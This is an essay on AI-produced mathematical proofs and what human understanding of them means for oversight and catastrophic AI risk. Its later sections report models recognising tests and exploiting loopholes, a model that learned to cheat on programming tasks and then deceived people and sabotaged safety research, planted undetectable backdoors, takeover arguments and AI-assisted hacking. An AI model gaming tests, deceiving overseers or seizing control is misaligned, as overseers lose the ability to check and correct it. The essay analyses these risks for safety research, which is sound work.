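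About eight hours after the announcement, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The news agency IANS (2026) reported that these would need to be resolved before mathematicians could accept the proof. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors can be slips that an author could fix, but they also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft assumes what it sets out to prove.

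An expert reading Masullo's pages could follow the reasoning in many places, but anyone who came away thinking they knew why the hypothesis was true was mistaken. A readable argument gives people the third grade of comprehension only if it is correct. Machine checking did more to reveal the mistake in a few days than careful human reading had in months.

### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

Scientific American's *The Scariest Problem in Math* (2026) describes a 2024 workshop at which several mathematicians agreed that they didn't care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. Two years later, they had a solution but no proof they could read.

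De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this isn't much of an achievement. They say a proof has traditionally justified belief by being something mathematicians can grasp and share. Someone who reads it can see for herself that the theorem is true instead of taking an expert's word for it. Formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal because a machine can check every step, but De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to reconsider. They admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians have learned to catch over time.

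A mathematician who doubts Alpöge's proof can run the check on her own computer instead of taking anyone's word that it succeeds. She still has to trust the software, and she learns nothing about primes from running the check.

A proof can be valuable without helping anyone understand why a result is true, because it still establishes that the result is true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Their conclusions are now all established, and some have practical uses. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast way to test whether a number is prime, but it was guaranteed to give the right answer only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers the version Miller needed, so the test is now guaranteed to work,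 whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

"Empty" is therefore too strong. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians wanted more than to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. They hoped a proof would require ideas that also explained other things about numbers. The code may well contain those ideas. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related number systems, although that work still relies on three published theorems that nobody has formalized in Lean.

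Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof that he didn't fully understand. Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. A proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but Persiflage thinks the proof and the understanding are now clearly two different things. Persiflage compares the proof to a book that Alpöge found in a vast library, and concludes that "the work on RH can begin" now that everyone can try to read it.

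### Tao's case for digesting proofs

Tao had warned of this situation three months earlier. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) wrote that "we may soon be faced with" a verified proof of a major result that no one understands well enough to explain. The essay is based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians.

Tao starts from the simple aim of solving as many open problems as possible and asks what that aim leaves out. Someone has to verify the solutions, since most claimed proofs of famous conjectures are wrong. Someone has to write them up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest them and use the ideas in their own work. Finally, the best results enter the textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and thinks many applications become possible only after it.

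When proofs were scarce, mathematicians could focus mostly on the first stage, finding a proof, because the later stages tended to follow. A person who spent years on a hard problem usually understood the solution, gave talks about it and taught it to students. AI breaks this connection by making proofs abundant. In a trial that Tao cites, experts gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them, for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once. McBurnett downloaded the accompanying Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but did not claim to understand any of them.

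Good writing alone won't make AI proofs easy to understand. Tao observes that their grammar is nearly perfect, but they often spend pages on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones. Even when the writing improves, a proof may be too smooth. A human author who found a step difficult tends to leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful argument or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down. Tao learned a great deal as a young man from struggling through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers.

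Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and reorganising what others have proved. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof as incomplete until someone can explain it properly, even if a computer has verified it.

The first part of this advice looks right, and the response to the Riemann proof is already an example of it. The rule about publishing is harder to defend in this case. If Alpöge had kept the code private until he could lecture on all of it, the dozens of people who checked it couldn't have done so, and Rubinstein and Adriazola couldn't have started on their accounts. A compromise would be to release such a proof as data and reserve the credit for the people who make sense of it.

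Some mathematicians resent the extra work. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has little sympathy for that complaint but shares the concern about understanding. He expects that if people understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could put them to many new uses, some of them practical. The alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

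### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Yates compares the Riemann proof to *move 37*, a famous move in computer Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Professionals generally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000, and some commentators thought it was a mistake.

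Anyone could see that AlphaGo won the game, and professionals could soon explain the move. The stone gave AlphaGo influence over the centre of the board, which was worth more than the territory AlphaGo gave up. Players have since had ten years to study such programs, so Go offers better evidence than mathematics about how well human understanding catches up.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller difference meant a better move. After AlphaGo appeared, the quality of human moves rose markedly. Players also made more moves that no one had tried before,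 and these were better than earlier novel moves.

Seeing an AI's moves may not have been enough for professionals to improve. In an earlier study, Shin and two other colleagues found that professionals improved when they could use programs that showed the lines of play behind a choice, but not from observing an AI's moves alone. This fits Tao's concern about AI systems that reveal little about how they reached a proof.

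Better play doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. A program judged the moves, so players could have raised their scores by memorising the openings it rated highly without knowing why they worked. The increase in new moves counts against this, since players can't have copied all of them from old games. Some may have come from a computer, though.

### Teaching a program's concepts to grandmasters

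In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They tried to teach these concepts to four top grandmasters and tested whether the grandmasters could apply them in positions they hadn't seen.

AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers treated a concept as a direction v in the space of these lists. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred (z⁺) with inferior lines that it had also considered (z⁻), and looked for the simplest direction that ranked the preferred lines higher:

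$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}\ \text{ for every pair}$$

The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. This makes most of them zero, so the concept depends on only a few parts of the network's activity.

Many of the resulting directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. The first was whether another machine could learn the concept. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions. The second test was whether the concept was new, which they judged by whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could account for it better than patterns from the games of strong human players.

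Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of positions illustrating the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the last set than on the first, although some improved much more than others.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The result is still encouraging because the grandmasters learned only from examples, without names or verbal explanations for the concepts, yet they seem to have picked up something they could use elsewhere. That is more than following the steps of a solution, even if none of them could have defined the concept.

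### A backlog or a permanent gap?

So far, people have made progress wherever they have had time to study a result. Long proofs have also become much shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, with a gap, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages. Alpöge expects his own proof to become far simpler too, and says that great difficulty is a sign that mathematicians don't yet have the right concepts.

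But a backlog can be permanent even if people could understand every result in it. Suppose mathematicians can digest 100 difficult results a year, and AI produces 300. After ten years, 2,000 would be waiting. A few famous ones, such as the Riemann proof, would attract hundreds of readers, and the rest might never have any. AI can help shorten and explain the results, but someone still has to read the explanations, and the number of expert readers grows slowly.

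Some results may also have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. None of the cases from 2026 shows this, and the Riemann proof is only two weeks old. The proof would be a stronger example if it stopped getting shorter while still thousands of pages long, and if specialists, after years of work, could confirm every part but not explain why the theorem was true.

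## What each picture implies for catastrophic risk

Mathematicians could spend years studying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because nothing bad would happen while they read it. People may not have that much time to understand a powerful AI that acts in the world. If AI stays savant-like, the main dangers are that someone misuses one superhuman skill, or that the system does harm because it lacks judgment. If AI surpasses people at nearly everything, they could lose control of it altogether.

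### Misuse of a single skill

A savant system can help cause a disaster if a person supplies what it lacks. Someone who wants to cut off a city's electricity can supply the goal and choose the target. If the only obstacle is breaking into the control system, an AI that is good only at hacking is enough. Morris and colleagues warn that an unexpected jump in AI's ability to find software flaws could compromise power grids or banks before anyone has strengthened their defences.

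An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had roughly this division of labour. Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

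Newer models need less help. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 per attempt. The network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could capture a well-protected one.

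AI models do much better on written biology tests than their users do in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

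In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. About half could use leading models available between June and August 2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

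This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks. A trial this small would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The models are also more than a year older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The trial did not cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skills novices lack.

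### The Golem Problem

A savant system could also cause harm that nobody intends. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that carries out orders with great strength and no judgment. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for a system with superhuman ability in a narrow area but too little common sense to operate safely. It may pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences. Suppose a hospital tells such a system to stop an intruder on its network. The system might disconnect every machine, which would stop the intruder but also cut off the monitors in intensive care.

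How much damage an AI system with poor judgment can do depends largely on what it controls. When Mollick told a group of agents to "polish" their work, they wrote an 87,000-word rulebook, which wasted computing time but was otherwise harmless. The same lack of judgment in software that runs a power grid could leave millions of people without electricity.

Morris and colleagues also suggest that a savant-like system is less likely to escape human control than one with even abilities. They reason that a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan across several fields has to rely on people to do the parts it can't, and those people can notice what it is doing.

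That protection works only if the people filling the gaps want to prevent harm, and in the espionage campaign they were the attackers. Other AI systems might also fill the gaps, which is part of Schneider's Megasystem Control Problem. People who have approved a system's last thousand requests may also not look closely at the next one.

### The floor of general ability

Morris and colleagues distinguish a system's *floor*, the level it reaches across all its abilities, from the *spikes* that rise above it. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on spikes in dangerous skills, such as hacking or biology. Morris and colleagues think a rising floor is also an important warning. For example, planning a biological attack requires reasoning, coding and knowledge of biology, and a system with a higher floor is more likely to be able to combine them. They also expect a higher floor to make new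 dangerous spikes more likely.

Two systems could be equally good at finding software flaws even if one loses track of its plan after an hour and the other recovers from its mistakes and continues for a week. They would get the same score on a test of hacking skill alone. GPT-5's most obvious weakness on the ten-ability score was that it could not retain what it had learned, so better memory could make existing skills more dangerous without improving them.

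Morris and colleagues want developers to track spikes as well as the floor. They say watching only the floor would be "not enough", since it could leave people unprepared for a sudden spike. They also ask for research into whether measures such as the jaggedness index are related to real harm, which nobody has yet established.

The floor seems more informative about the risk of an AI acting on its own, because the AI then has to do everything itself. It is less informative about misuse, because a competent criminal can provide the judgment and planning. A government that waited for the floor to rise before worrying about AI-assisted hacking would have been unprepared for the 2025 campaign.

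### A mind far beyond ours

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known argument that a more general AI would be fatal to humanity. Developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that only loosely match what the developers wanted. They argue that an AI with almost any such goal would have a use for the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also far more intelligent than people, they argue, it would win the resulting conflict.

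Critics often ask how a program without a body could defeat eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares tell one detailed story about an AI called Sable, but they don't predict that events would follow it. Their main answer is that people should not expect to foresee the method, just as an Aztec watching the first Spanish ship arrive could not have worked out that its crew had sticks that killed from a distance.

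In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gave a more precise example. If someone sent the plans for an air conditioner back several centuries, a skilled craftsman could perhaps build it and still be surprised when cold air came out, because he wouldn't know that gases cool when they expand. Similarly, people might see a superintelligence's whole plan and still be unable to tell what the plan would do.

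This is a stronger claim than that a beginner can't predict a champion's chess moves, because the beginner knows all the rules and the craftsman doesn't. The claim is most plausible in fields that people know they understand poorly, such as the workings of the brain. It is less plausible that an AI could win by breaking the conservation of energy.

The Aztec example supports the argument less well than it appears to, because the Spaniards did not conquer the Aztecs simply by being cleverer. Guns mattered, but so did smallpox and the many thousands of local people who fought on the Spanish side. Still, the Aztecs could hardly have foreseen the epidemic, so the example does show that the decisive cause of a defeat can be something the losers have never heard of.

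### Replies to Yudkowsky and Soares

Several reviewers objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's case depends on AI going very quickly from manageable to overwhelming, an assumption it does little to defend. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point in a review the same year, arguing that if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems, learn from their failures and use them to help control stronger ones. He added that an AI whose goals are slightly wrong won't necessarily try to seize power.

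Yudkowsky and Soares answer that gradual progress doesn't remove the most dangerous step. Developers can test their methods only on AIs that are too weak to take over, but those methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so.

The more the two cases differ, the more serious this problem is. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should often carry over to the next. The evidence so far fits steady improvement better than a single leap, but METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, which leaves less time to learn each lesson.

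Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the other main assumption, that greater intelligence would bring overwhelming power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published a few months before the book, they argue that some tasks leave little room to outperform skilled people with good tools. Their examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Even a superhuman forecaster couldn't know the result of an election that depends on the weather.

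This limits what an AI could do by talking and predicting, but it doesn't apply to every field. Mathematics turned out to have a lot of room above human ability. An AI also doesn't have to be better at everything to win a conflict. It would need enough skill in the areas that decide the conflict, and no weakness that its opponents could find in time.

KataGo had such a weakness, but the attacker that exploited it had practised against a frozen copy. People in conflict with an AI might have no copy to practise on, and the AI could change its behaviour after each defeat. Its gaps would give them a chance only if they could find one quickly and exploit it.

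### Why oversight weakens without understanding

Oversight usually means that a person can check an AI's work and stop the AI if something is wrong. People can check a formal proof without understanding it, because the theorem states exactly what they want to know. Most requests are much less exact. For example, someone who asks for a better program to run a power grid can't list everything the program must never do.

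The usual alternative is to test the program on many cases. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance that it would pass 3,000 independent tests in a row is

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

An engineer who sees a program pass 3,000 tests without a failure can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, as long as the tests resemble real use. But a program that runs a power grid and makes a million decisions a day could still fail hundreds of times daily, and the tests may not have included the coldest night in a century. Knowing why the program worked would let the engineer predict when it would stop working. Without that explanation, she has to hope that the next winter will be like the ones in the tests.

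The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Good results alone can't guarantee that a program is safe, even after extensive testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. A bank could buy a program that makes sensible lending decisions on every application its staff try, yet someone with a secret key could turn any refusal into an approval by altering the application very slightly. For one training method, even reading all the program's parameters would not reveal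 the backdoor. In this proof people plant the backdoors, and no one has shown that an AI has done the same.

A supervisor who blocks every action he can't explain loses much of the benefit of using a superhuman system. He would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37, for example. If he instead approves such actions because earlier ones turned out well, he is relying on the system's record and can no longer tell whether a particular decision is sound. Competition makes approval more tempting, since a rival who approves more actions will move faster.

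Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI accept that this could be a problem even for an AI with good goals. In a November 2026 essay, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

### Powerful systems without general autonomy

If the danger lies in a single system that is both broad and able to act by itself, developers could choose to build other kinds of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest risk comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in Aguirre's sense but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre wants governments to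 cap the computing power used to train and run AI, with a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine all three properties.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, proposes building AI with broad abilities but no autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a *Scientist AI* with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is. The system would have no goals of its own. Researchers could ask it whether a drug is likely to be toxic, for example, but it would not order the ingredients itself.

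Bengio and his co-authors suggest using a Scientist AI to guard more autonomous systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that took 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The guard would also need to understand the consequences of the agent's plans to avoid approving harmful ones, so it might have to be about as knowledgeable as the agent.

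AlphaFold shows that narrow systems can be extremely useful, so these proposals would keep many of AI's benefits. Keeping systems within the proposed boundaries would be harder, because the boundaries are easy to cross. A chatbot that can say what to do next becomes an agent once someone adds software that carries out its suggestions and asks for the next step. Gwern Branwen argues that companies have a commercial reason to turn tools into agents, and many systems in 2026 already work this way. Developers also get much of the ability they sell from broad pretraining, so a rule requiring narrow training would be expensive to follow.

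Neither proposal does much to prevent misuse. A narrow system that designs proteins could help design a toxin, and an honest Scientist AI could answer a terrorist's questions unless its operators restricted what it could answer. Keeping AI narrow or passive reduces the risk that it will act against people by itself and should make that risk easier to monitor, but people would still have to control each dangerous skill.

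### A limit measured by perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose allowing AI to become broad and autonomous while limiting how far it gets ahead of people. They present this as a way to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they say the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

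The measure they suggest is *perplexity*, which comes from pretraining. A model fresh from pretraining reads text it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. Let p be the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Over N fragments,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gave the correct fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and lower is better for both.

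Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.7.

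These numbers don't measure how far AI has exceeded people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people did worse than even small language models at this task. On perplexity alone, AI passed people years ago, when it still failed at simple arithmetic. Researchers would have to find out which abilities appear at each level of perplexity, and the order might not be predictable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale.

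Perplexity also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that a limit based on loss does not account for reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

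| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that laws focused on the scale of pretraining have this weakness.

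Kaplan worries that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to the reply quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A model that finds a way to cheat during reinforcement learning learns to do it again. In a November 2025 experiment, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

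Developers could also cheat on the perplexity measure itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any fragment containing one, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but there could be subtler ones. Each company also currently measures loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent organisation could fix this fairly easily with a shared test.

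Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* allows a rough estimate of how much a limit would slow AI down. It compares open-weight reasoning models and finds that ability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the open-weight frontier. If the leading companies followed the same pattern, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would have more reason to improve the rest of their training.

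Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided that an independent body enforces it. They would prefer a limit that also restricts new training methods, because companies could otherwise save up improvements and use them all at once when the limit is lifted. Altman and Brockman don't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

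That criticism is harsh for a proposal less than a week old, but perplexity isn't enough on its own. A single number would be most useful if one underlying ability drove all the others, and even then it would have to reflect what models learn after pretraining. If abilities develop separately, two models with the same loss could differ greatly at hacking or biology. Kaplan also calls for evaluators who work inside the companies. They could test dangerous skills one by one and check whether people can still monitor the models, which is the condition Altman and Brockman want to set for the first limit.
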